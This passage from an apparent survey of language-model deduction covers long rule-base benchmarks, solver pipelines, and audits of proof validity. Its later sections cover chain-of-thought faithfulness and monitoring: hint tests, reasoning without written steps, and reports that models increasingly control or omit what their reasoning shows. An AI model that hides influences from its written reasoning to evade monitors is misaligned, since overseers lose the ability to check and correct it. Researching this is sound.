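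The models answered "unprovable" more often as depth increased. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable and got 91 of the 100 unprovable ones right, for a total score of 47%. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. A high score on unprovable queries is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning at these depths, since a model that answers "unprovable" whenever it fails to find a proof would also score high.

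### Separating depth from length

Deeper PROLONG questions also have much longer programs, so the main results cannot separate the effects of depth and length. In an initial statistical analysis, length accounted for nearly all of the decline, but this estimate was unreliable because depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97).

Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked four open-weight models about conclusions at several depths within each one. At depth 0, where the answer is a single given fact, average accuracy was 99% in the original short programs but 86% in the new, longer ones (median 2,604 tokens). In the longer programs, accuracy fell to 68% at depth 10. Length and depth lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

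A longer program also contains more rules that a shallow query does not need, so these irrelevant rules probably cause part of the length effect. Whatever its cause, the effect matters for modular provers, because an inference module that receives only two or three sentences performs the same small task however large the rule base is, although the selection module still has to search all of it.

PROLONG gives the models text already written in Prolog, so nothing has to be translated and the interpreter answers every question correctly in under half a second. The results are strong evidence against using a language model for deduction when the rules are already formal, but PROLONG doesn't test how well a solver pipeline would handle 1,820 rules in English.

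Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar collapse a year earlier in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. They introduced DeepRD, a set of path-finding problems that they also reworded as if-then rules, and measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to find the right first step. On the reworded problems, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. The reasoning models rarely hit their token limits. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link stated in the prompt.

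### Longer proofs in English

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of depth in English by extending their ProverQA-style problems to 17 steps. The last column of the table shows the score pⁿ predicts for the middle of each range, with p set to 0.9686 to match the model's score in the first row.

| Steps | Model alone (%) | With a solver (%) | Solver's lead (points) | Predicted by pⁿ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
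| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 0.7 | 95 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 0.7 | 88 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 | 79 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 69 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 14.3 | 61 |

At 14 to 17 steps, the pipeline retained 76.7% of its accuracy at 1 to 2 steps, while the model alone retained 62.2%.

The formula fits the single model's scores surprisingly well, but those scores are averages, and accuracy differed greatly between labels. At 14 to 17 steps, the model was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "uncertain", 43% of the true statements and 29% of the false ones. As on PROLONG, the model lost accuracy mainly on statements that a longer search would have settled.

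The solver pipeline made the same kind of error less often. It got 98% of the "uncertain" questions right at this depth, but only 58% of the true statements and 56% of the false ones. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the translation, since longer proofs don't make the solver less reliable. With more sentences, the language model is less likely to define each property once and reuse it consistently. If it wrote R1's conclusion as Rough(x) and R2's condition as IsRough(x), the solver could not connect the two rules and would answer "uncertain".

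Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew, separately from the effect of depth. The single model scored 89.0% and the pipeline 90.9% on problems with at most 6 rules, compared with 65.1% and 75.7% on problems with 12 or more. Adding copies of the facts and rules with different people's names did little harm to accuracy. Adding irrelevant rules that formed their own lines of reasoning lowered the single model's score from 83.0% to 77.0% and the pipeline's from 86.7% to 83.7%.

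The exact size of the solver's lead is uncertain. The unequal prompts described earlier favor the solver, but discarding problems on which the solver and model disagreed favors the single model. The step counts may also be too high. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) audited the original ProverQA in *Certify What You Plant* and found that in 54% of its hardest problems, the conclusion follows from fewer premises than the official reasoning uses.

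Juran and colleagues built 600 problems without such shortcuts. Each has between 1 and 20 steps that every proof must include under a stated set of inference rules. On statements that needed 13 or more steps to prove or disprove, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right every time and Gemma-4-31B was right 95% of the time. The third model, gpt-oss-120b, was right only 10% of the time, and only 13% with higher reasoning effort. Here too, the errors were answers of "neutral", this dataset's word for unknown. In every error that the researchers traced by hand, the model had reported a premise as missing when it was in the text.

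A perfect score on 20 steps is consistent with the collapse on PROLONG because the two tests measure proofs differently. Juran and colleagues count all the steps in a proof, while depth in PROLONG is the length of the longest path. A PROLONG program of depth 6 has about 23 rules, and the four open-weight models averaged 90% at that depth. At depth 20, the proof is about 90 times as long as the longest ones in *Certify What You Plant*. Good current models can therefore handle a proof of 20 steps, and the evidence of collapse comes from proofs with hundreds or thousands of steps.

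Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report success on even longer proofs in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They gave sixteen small open-weight models unbranched chains of up to 128 rules, and most stayed at or near 100% accuracy. But every correct answer in this part of the test was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. Some models may have done roughly that. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain, the instruction-tuned models usually still answered "True".

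### Letting the model call a solver

A defender of reasoning models can reply that a language model can write and run a program to apply 1,820 rules instead of applying them itself. The same training that teaches a model to reason can teach it when to use a tool, and then the solver no longer needs a pipeline built around it.

Connecting a model to a solver is now straightforward. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) makes Prolog available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. On 400 rule-base questions of depths 2 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100% when they translated each question for Prolog. Without Prolog, Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 100%, and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.8%.

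The reasoning models scored higher with Prolog than without it on 200 questions chosen for an unusual treatment of negation. In this dataset, a rule that requires Charlie not to be dull applies as long as no given fact states that Charlie is dull, even if other rules imply it. Although the prompts explained this, the models sometimes reverted to the usual reading without Prolog and scored 95% and 94%. With Prolog, they scored 100% and 99%, because the translated program encoded the unusual reading. However, these questions are no deeper than ProofWriter's, and the researchers' software always ran the same translate-and-run loop, so the models never had to decide whether to use Prolog.

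*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision with 100 hard puzzles written in Chinese, whose backgrounds average about 8,700 characters. These are constraint puzzles rather than rule bases, and the solver must find the arrangements that satisfy many linked conditions. Seven models tried them unaided, then with a sandbox where they could write and run code, and finally with the sandbox plus a library for modelling logic problems. Each attempt could take up to three hours.

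| Model | Unaided (%) | Sandbox (%) | Sandbox and library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |

No model scored above 16% unaided, and the sandbox raised scores by 17 to 40 points. The models could import a solver in the sandbox, but six of the seven mostly wrote plain Python that listed possible arrangements and filtered out those that broke a rule. The seventh, GPT-5.6 Sol, split its attempts about evenly between the two approaches. The library helped five models and hurt two. A model that picks the wrong operation or mistranslates a rule can correctly solve a different problem from the one it was given.

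These models are newer than those tested in PROLONG, which came out between February and April 2026, and models have been getting better at reasoning without tools. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the hard puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, by chain of thought, and 62.1% when it wrote Python for a constraint solver. On a sample of ZebraLogic puzzles in *HyperLogic*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% without tools. With later models, the collapse seen at depth 20 in PROLONG may likewise move to greater depths.

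### Tools and the case for modules

Whether the sandbox results favor end-to-end models depends on whether the term includes models that use outside programs. The models chose their own methods, and no designer had split the deduction into roles, which fits Sutton's argument. But strictly speaking, an end-to-end reasoning model has no outside modules, and models without them failed on these puzzles at least 84% of the time. The improvement came from having a conventional program do the search, so the results support the division of labor in solver pipelines, not the one in Selection-Inference or LogicTree.

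*LEAD* (2026) offers some support for splitting up the deduction as well. Based on experiments with long algorithmic puzzles, it calls breaking up the task a prerequisite for stable performance. For rule bases, this would favor modules that each see only a small part of the text. But a modular prover that made one inference call per rule would need at least 1,820 calls for a typical PROLONG proof of depth 20, and LogicTree's limit was 80. Even with perfect selection, each inference would have to be right 99.96% of the time to give an even chance of a correct proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not test a modular prover, so it is unknown how well one would do.

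If a solver does the deduction, the model only has to translate the English rules, though a large rule base gives it many chances to get one wrong. Translation errors are easier to contain than deduction errors because the model can translate or recheck one rule without having derived anything from another. But it must still use matching names across the whole text, and Wang and colleagues' pipeline often failed to do that.

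The choice of tool also affects what a reader can check. Mensfelt and colleagues' Prolog interface can return a proof tree for each answer. A Python script that filters arrangements usually prints only the ones that remain, so a reader who doubts the answer has to check the code.

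## Whether right answers rest on valid proofs

A label score doesn't show whether a model's argument supports its answer. Some researchers test this by checking the reasoning that models write alongside correct answers. Others ask models to write the whole proof in a notation that a program can check.

Good reasoning models do well at both finding answers and proving them on short deductions. On very long deductions and competition mathematics, many right answers come with wrong or incomplete reasoning.

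### Ten models and a theorem prover

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, audited 10,830 answers to true-or-false questions. Ten models, half of them reasoning models, each answered 1,083 questions from ProofWriter, FOLIO and a later version of PrOntoQA. The newest model was o4-mini, from April 2025. A program split each answer into sentences and discarded hedged ones, such as those containing "possible". The audit then had four steps:

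1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the statement in question and the model's reasoning steps into formal logic.
2. The theorem prover Vampire tests whether the translated premises give the known answer. If they don't, GPT-4o tries again, up to three attempts in all.
3. Vampire compares each reasoning step with the premises. The step may follow from them, contradict them or do neither.
4. The program collects the steps that follow, and Vampire tests whether those steps alone settle the statement.

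This sorts right answers into four classes. Here they are for the question of whether Anne is kind:

| Class | All steps follow | Good steps settle the question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes | The three-step proof, with its facts and rules |
| T2 | No | Yes | The same proof, plus the claim that Anne is green |
| T3 | Yes | No | "Anne is cold and cold people are rough, so she is rough." |
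| T4 | No | No | "Anne is big, and big people are kind." |

DeepSeek-R1 reached T1 on more than 96% of the PrOntoQA questions. General models such as Llama 3.1 8B labeled these questions about as accurately, but often without valid reasoning. On ProofWriter, even the reasoning models sometimes gave right answers with incomplete or invalid arguments. Some right answers were coincidental. For example, when given the statement that Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 instead proved that Anne is big, and its answer was right only because both statements were true.

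The audit is less strict than a proof checker because it compares each step with the whole rule base instead of only the lines the step relies on. For example, the argument "Anne is rough, so she is red, and red people are kind" omits the requirement that Anne be big, but it would still reach T1 because the rule base implies that she is red. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some T1 answers skip premises.

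The audit also depends on GPT-4o's translations. It gave no verdict on about 32% of the FOLIO answers, whose English is more varied, but on only about 1% of the others. To test the verdicts, the researchers labeled the steps of 20 answers per model and dataset by hand. On ProofWriter, the audit's macro F1 score averaged 91% across models but was only 52% for DeepSeek-R1. Macro F1 gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, so a few mistakes on a rare verdict can lower it sharply. Still, the audit scored 100% for R1 on PrOntoQA, so its finding there is more secure than its findings about R1 on ProofWriter.

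Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge the steps without a theorem prover. On ProofWriter, their macro F1 scores averaged 49% and 42%. Both often rejected correct steps that combined several inferences, and both confused false statements with undetermined ones. Models of that generation were therefore poor substitutes for a theorem prover.

### Right about "unprovable", wrong about why

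The reasons models give for their answers are much less reliable at depth 22 of PROLONG, where most models do little better than chance. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined the reasons two models gave when they correctly answered "unprovable". A sound explanation has to identify the one fact that the generator had spoiled.

For GPT-5.5's 84 correct answers, the summaries of its hidden reasoning gave these reasons:

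| Reason in the summary | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Another fact, which was in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| None, only the final answer | 14 |

The stated reason was false in 21 cases. The 29 summaries with a vague reason or none are harder to interpret, because the hidden reasoning may have contained more. GPT-5.5 named the right fact in 34 of the other 55 cases, or 62%.

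DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, and its full chain of thought can be read. Only about ten (11%) of its 91 correct answers came with a chain of thought that mentioned the missing fact. When it wrongly called provable queries unprovable, it justified this by saying that conditions were unmet when the program satisfied them.

These counts are approximate because GPT-5.5 itself judged the reasons. The researchers report checking 10% of its judgments by hand for the wrong answers, but they report no such check for the right ones. They also didn't audit correct answers of "provable", where a full proof would use about 2,400 rules.

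### Competition mathematics

Mathematics problems with a short final answer also let a model be right without a proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a test of 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medalists. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. A simple example is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a few numbers suggests that C is 2, but proving it takes an argument that covers every positive a and b.

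One language-model judge compares the final answer with the correct one. Four others each check for one kind of fault: generalizing from examples, leaving gaps in the argument, relying on rounded numbers, and miscalculating. A solution counts as sound only if it passes all five.

OpenAI's o1 got 62.5% of the answers right, but only 8% of its solutions were sound, mainly because they lacked justification. While 99.5% of its solutions passed the judge that checked calculations, only 34.5% passed the one that checked for generalizing from examples, and 17.5% passed the one that checked for gaps. A gap differs from an invented rule such as "big people are kind" because the missing argument may exist. o1 may even have worked it out in its hidden chain of thought, but a reader of the solution cannot tell.

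Later models vary widely. The table uses IneqMath's leaderboard, whose newest entries date from August 2025. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Right and sound (%) | Sound share of right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| o3 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 73.0 | 9.5 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 preview | 66.0 | 46.0 | 70 |
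| Grok 4 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 66.5 | 47.0 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 73.0 | 15.5 | 21 |

Grok 4 had the most right answers in this group but tied with o1 for the fewest sound solutions. GPT-5 had fewer right answers than Grok 4 but almost six times as many sound solutions. o1 could output up to 10,000 tokens and the other models 30,000 or 40,000, but this doesn't explain why o1 had so few sound solutions. With a 40,000-token limit, o1 got more answers right (68%) but produced slightly fewer sound solutions (7.5%).

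Some of the variation may come from how fully each model writes up its work. Only 14% of Grok 4's solutions passed the judge that checks for gaps, compared with 69% of GPT-5's. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a manual review of four leading models, in which o4-mini tended to write steps that were too short or truncated, even at high reasoning effort. The reviewers also found outright errors on a set of especially difficult questions. For example, GPT-5 simplified an expression without considering that a denominator could be zero.

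The IneqMath scores also depend on the judges. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions and found strong agreement overall, with an average F1 of 0.93. The calculation judge was the weakest, with an accuracy of 71%.

*GTBench* (2026) provides newer evidence, using both human graders and a language-model judge to score proofs in graph theory. GPT-5 scored 81% with the human graders and 82% with the judge. Agreement was worse for a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 21% with the human graders and 36% with the judge. The graders had trouble finding the main argument in its very long answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 9% with the human graders, or 18% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recent models can therefore still fail to write sound proofs, and a language-model judge may be too generous to a weak model.

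### Proofs that a program accepts

Formal notation removes the need for such judges. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs. The problems use abstract symbols, so knowledge of the world does not help.

The easiest proof-writing task has 400 problems, most with no more than three basic statements. Models write their proofs in NDL, a small language with rules such as "from A and B, conclude A". Arkoudas and Batzoglou score the proofs twice, once with a strict checker and once with a tolerant one that repairs small mistakes.

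Gemini 2.5 Pro made one such slip when it took apart a statement of the form A & B & C. In NDL this means A & (B & C), so its left part is A. Gemini parsed it as (A & B) & C and took A & B as the left part. Its plan for the proof was right, but the strict checker rejected the step. The tolerant checker accepts many such mistakes. It also adds missing brackets and ignores double negation, but it rejects any step whose conclusion does not follow.

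A harder task has 300 problems and uses a simpler language, NDL₀. Each step in NDL₀ states a conclusion and cites up to five earlier formulas, and the checker calls a solver to test whether the conclusion follows from them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit of five after OpenAI models submitted one-line "proofs" that cited all the premises at once. Such proofs can be valid but give a reader no reasoning to follow.

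The table shows the share of proofs, in percent, that each checker accepted.

| Model | Easy task, strict | Easy task, tolerant | Hard task, strict | Hard task, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 67 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 41 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 33 | 37 |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 85 | 36 | 48 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 19 | 22 |
| o3-mini | 25 | 41 | 2 | 3 |
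| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 21 | 60 | 2 | 13 |

The tolerant score measures reasoning better, while the strict score shows how often an ordinary checker would certify a first attempt. The strict score matters less if the model can try again after seeing the checker's error message, because errors in form are probably easy to fix.

LogicTree beat o3-mini, but o3-mini was much worse at writing proofs than its successors. On the easy task, the strict checker accepted only 25% of o3-mini's proofs, compared with 84% or more for the three best models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not test a modular prover, so their results don't show how LogicTree would compare with the newer models.

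The overall scores on the hard task understate how well the best models handle rule bases. Forty of its 300 problems consist of facts and if-then rules that form a long chain, much like Anne's. To make the chains less obvious, the generator rewrites some rules in an equivalent form, as if R1 read "people who are not rough are not cold". Most of the top models solved nearly all of these problems, but o3 solved 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking solved 55%. On one problem, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found the same eight-step proof, about half as long as Vampire's.

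The models lose most of their points on problems that depend on a hidden counting argument, which ordinary generated rule bases don't contain. In one family, some premises together imply that at least a certain number of statements are true, and others imply that fewer are. No premise contains a number, and no small group of premises is contradictory, so a model has to combine them all to work out the total. Every model solved fewer than 40% of these problems.

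Some models gave up or denied that a proof existed, although every conclusion in the task follows from its premises. GPT-5.2 answered one problem with a supposed counterexample instead of a proof. On another, o3 wrote that a full derivation would need several hundred lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro proved it in fewer than 50 steps.

### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the failed proofs contain elementary mistakes. In a proof for problem 96 of the hard task, GPT-5.2 had already established `A16 | A15`, meaning that at least one of the two statements is true, and had named this result `a16-or-a15`. It then wrote:

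`A15 from a16-or-a15`

This is like learning that Anne is either kind or quiet and concluding that she is quiet. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked GPT-5.2 about this inference in isolation, the model consistently rejected it and gave the obvious counterexample, in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake when it concluded A4 from A10 and the rule that A4 implies A10. With Anne's rules, that would be like concluding that she is cold because she is rough and cold people are rough. The premise listed just before that rule would have made the step valid, so Gemini may have confused the two, but other errors can't be explained this way.

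Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took every proof with a logical error that nine leading models had written, picked one invalid step from each, and showed it to the model that had written it. Every model rejected all of its own invalid steps and gave suitable counterexamples. On a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard), each model's average difficulty rating for these questions was below 2.

The Epistemic Stability Index turns these results into a score between 0 and 1. Let x be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects when it sees the step alone. The index is then

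ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The score ranges from 0, for a model that contradicts itself in every proof, to 1, for a model that never does. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the first few contradictions lower the score more than later ones.

| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, out of 300 | Share (%) | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20 | 0.61 |
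| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54 | 0.27 |

The share of proofs that conflict with a model's own judgments is a better guide than the index, which is easy to misread. Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments, but the count behind the score gives 19%. They also write that any model scoring below 0.5 contradicts itself in more than half its proofs, but Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.48 and did so in only 30%.

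Even 19% is a lot for a reader without a checker. Every conclusion in this task follows from its premises, so the reader would have a correct belief but a bad argument for it, for example that Anne is kind because big people are.

This is some evidence for separating the steps, as modular provers do, since the models were better at judging an inference when they saw it alone. But the same benefit is available without a modular search. A single model can write the whole proof, and its steps can then be checked one at a time in separate calls, much as Tafjord and colleagues did with ProofWriter. The test doesn't show how many valid steps such a review would wrongly reject, because it included only invalid ones, though the counterexamples suggest that the models weren't rejecting everything.

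Reviewing a whole proof at once is harder. In another ProofGrid task, models check 300 proofs with a median length of about 72 steps. The researchers introduced an error into 53 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the faulty step in 88% of those 53 proofs, and GPT-5.2 found it in 64%. GPT-5.2 also rejected about 12% of the valid proofs. A correctly written conventional checker makes neither mistake, so a language-model reviewer is most useful when nobody has a formal version of the proof.

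### Mathematical proofs in Lean

In 2025, IneqMath translated its competition problems into Lean and gave several specialized theorem-proving models 32 attempts at each one. The best model proved only 14% of the problems.

A published Lean proof of a new theorem is little evidence of what single models can do, because it doesn't show whether a single model, a modular system or a person wrote it. Published successes also don't show how often attempts fail. ProofGrid's strict scores are better evidence of how often models fail, at least on short problems in propositional logic.

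## Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. It can be valid without being faithful, and vice versa. For example, a model might guess that "Anne is kind" is true because statements without "not" in them were usually true in training, then write a valid three-step proof only because the prompt asks for reasons. A proof checker would accept the proof even though a guess produced the answer.

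| What produced the answer "true" | What the model writes | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from the facts and rules | The three-step proof | Yes | Yes |
| A guess from the wording | The three-step proof | Yes | No |
| An invented rule that big people are kind | "Anne is big, and big people are kind." | No | Yes |
| A guess from the wording | "Anne is big, and big people are kind." | No | No |

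An overseer who has to act on a single answer needs a valid argument for it, wherever the argument came from. One who has to decide whether to keep using the system needs to know how it gets its answers, since a model that guesses from the wording will fail when the wording changes. For that decision, a faithful report of a bad inference is more useful than a proof the model didn't use to reach its answer, because the report reveals that the model invents rules.

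*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a broader term, monitorability, which it defines as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The chain of thought is one piece of that evidence, and its value depends on how faithful it is.

### Planting hints and altering steps

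Researchers can't yet read a network's computation well enough to compare it with the written reasoning, so they change something and see what happens to the answer.

To test faithfulness with a hint, researchers might first ask a model whether Anne is quiet, under the open-world assumption, and get the answer "unknown". They then ask again after adding a hint to the prompt, such as "a logic teacher thinks this is true". If the answer changes to "true", the hint is the likely cause, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the teacher. A chain of thought that leaves out the teacher and gives another reason, such as that big people are quiet, is unfaithful.

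In other tests, researchers alter the reasoning itself. They cut the chain of thought short or change a step, for example from "Anne is rough" to "Anne is not rough", and make the model answer from there. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered text may have played no part in it. Yu and colleagues used such a test on their small puzzle-solving model.

A model that still answers "true" after the change may have gone back to F1 and R1 and corrected the step, which is good reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was using the text, but the text may still omit other influences on the answer. Planting a hint can show that the text omits that hint's influence, but it can't reveal influences that nobody thought to test.

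*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) is an early study that bears directly on modular designs. A model split each question into parts and answered each part in a separate context. For Anne, one context might contain only the question of whether a cold person is rough, with no mention of kindness. The model's final answers depended more on the written reasoning than with an ordinary chain of thought, but they were somewhat less accurate. However, the model had no reasoning training, and the questions tested general knowledge rather than deduction from a rule base.

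Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports tests of whether two reasoning models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

### When the model needs its reasoning

The questions in such tests may have been too easy. If a model can answer without writing anything, it doesn't need its chain of thought, which may be a rationalization. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be monitored once the task makes it necessary. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this claim on four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families and found exceptions (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026).

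Their method compares how often a model gives a certain answer with and without a piece of information in the prompt. If the rate is a with the information and b without it, the information must have influenced at least (a − b)/a of the times the model gave that answer with the information present. For example, if a model picks a hinted option 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint influenced at least 75% of its picks of that option when the hint was present. If only 15% of the chains of thought behind those picks mention the hint, the monitorability score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. A score below 1 means the reasoning mentions the influence less often than it must have occurred.

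To make sure the reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model would have given the same answer less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the remaining correct diagnoses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Considering a patient's sex can be sound medicine, so these diagnoses may have been well founded even though the written reasoning was incomplete.

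A chain of thought can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. For example, a model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing before it can make a diagnosis, but then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass (one run through the network to produce the next token). Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when what the monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive forward passes. The experiments by Emmons and colleagues probably met that condition, and monitorability in them was close to perfect.

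A long deduction also seems to meet this condition, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones. But the decision to stop searching and answer "unknown" may take only one forward pass, and a hint could influence that decision without any sign of it in the text.

The 1% filter would not work on ProofWriter's labels, because a model that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time. It would suit questions with many possible answers, such as which fact is missing from a PROLONG program. The method also estimates how often a hint influenced a whole set of answers, but cannot identify which ones. This makes it less useful for justifying a particular answer than a proof checker, which checks each proof.

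### Deduction without written steps

How much a chain of thought reveals depends on how much the model can do without writing. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent operations it can carry out before each token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A three-step deduction is well within the limit, since the model that Clark and colleagues trained in 2020 answered questions up to depth 5 without writing any reasoning.

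In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do much longer reasoning without writing it out. Each problem gives the model if-then rules about made-up categories and a conclusion to prove, and the model must immediately name the next step of the proof. In the hardest problems, two chains of rules start from the same fact and only one of them leads to the conclusion.

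Suppose Anne's rule base also contained the rule "cold people are pale", followed by a long series of rules about pale people. To write "Anne is rough" and not "Anne is pale", the model would have to follow both chains far enough to determine which one ends in "kind". This distance is called the lookahead, and Rameshkumar and colleagues used it to measure difficulty when they tested R1 and o3.

The training began with short lookaheads and lengthened them in stages. A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters then chose the right step 98% of the time on problems with lookaheads up to 256. The same model, trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computation, reached about 45%, close to the result of picking one of the two chains at random. The successful model did all its searching before it wrote anything, so its proof would show the correct steps but not the search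 that found them.

Progress slowed as training continued. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the results, and these level off at lookaheads of about 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 0.41, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The figure of 235 is an extrapolation, since the largest model had reached only 133. The curve for the much smaller Qwen3 model levels off at about 324, so size is not the only factor.

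Some of the skill carried over to ordinary rule bases. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 54.9% on open-world ProofWriter after staged training, compared with 40.6% after equally long training without stages. However, the whole gain appeared at the end of training, as the staged model had scored 41.1%, 33.6% and 39.3% at three earlier points, and each figure comes from a single training run. On ProverQA, the stages made no significant difference. The synthetic results are stronger evidence, and they show that training can fit a long search into one forward pass, but not that current products have had such training.

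### What monitors could read in late 2026

Large commercial models have also become better at reasoning without writing. For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested models on 43 benchmarks with no chain of thought allowed. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

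At that pace, a horizon of 30 minutes was more than three years away. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to have reached it in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely, and notes that Astra was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks made of dependent steps, such as following a series of look-ups, which are much like simple deductions.

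AISI found a similar jump in mathematics, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026). Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take at most about 6.

These findings matter to UK AISI because developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor reviews the other system's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

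One of those properties is that models have little control over what their reasoning contains. According to 凤凰网, when AISI told models to leave certain content out, recent models succeeded more often than older ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that requires long reasoning, which fits what Bürger and colleagues expect.

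In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of ordinary text before any reasoning training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

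The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because better text prediction is a main goal of building larger models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words.

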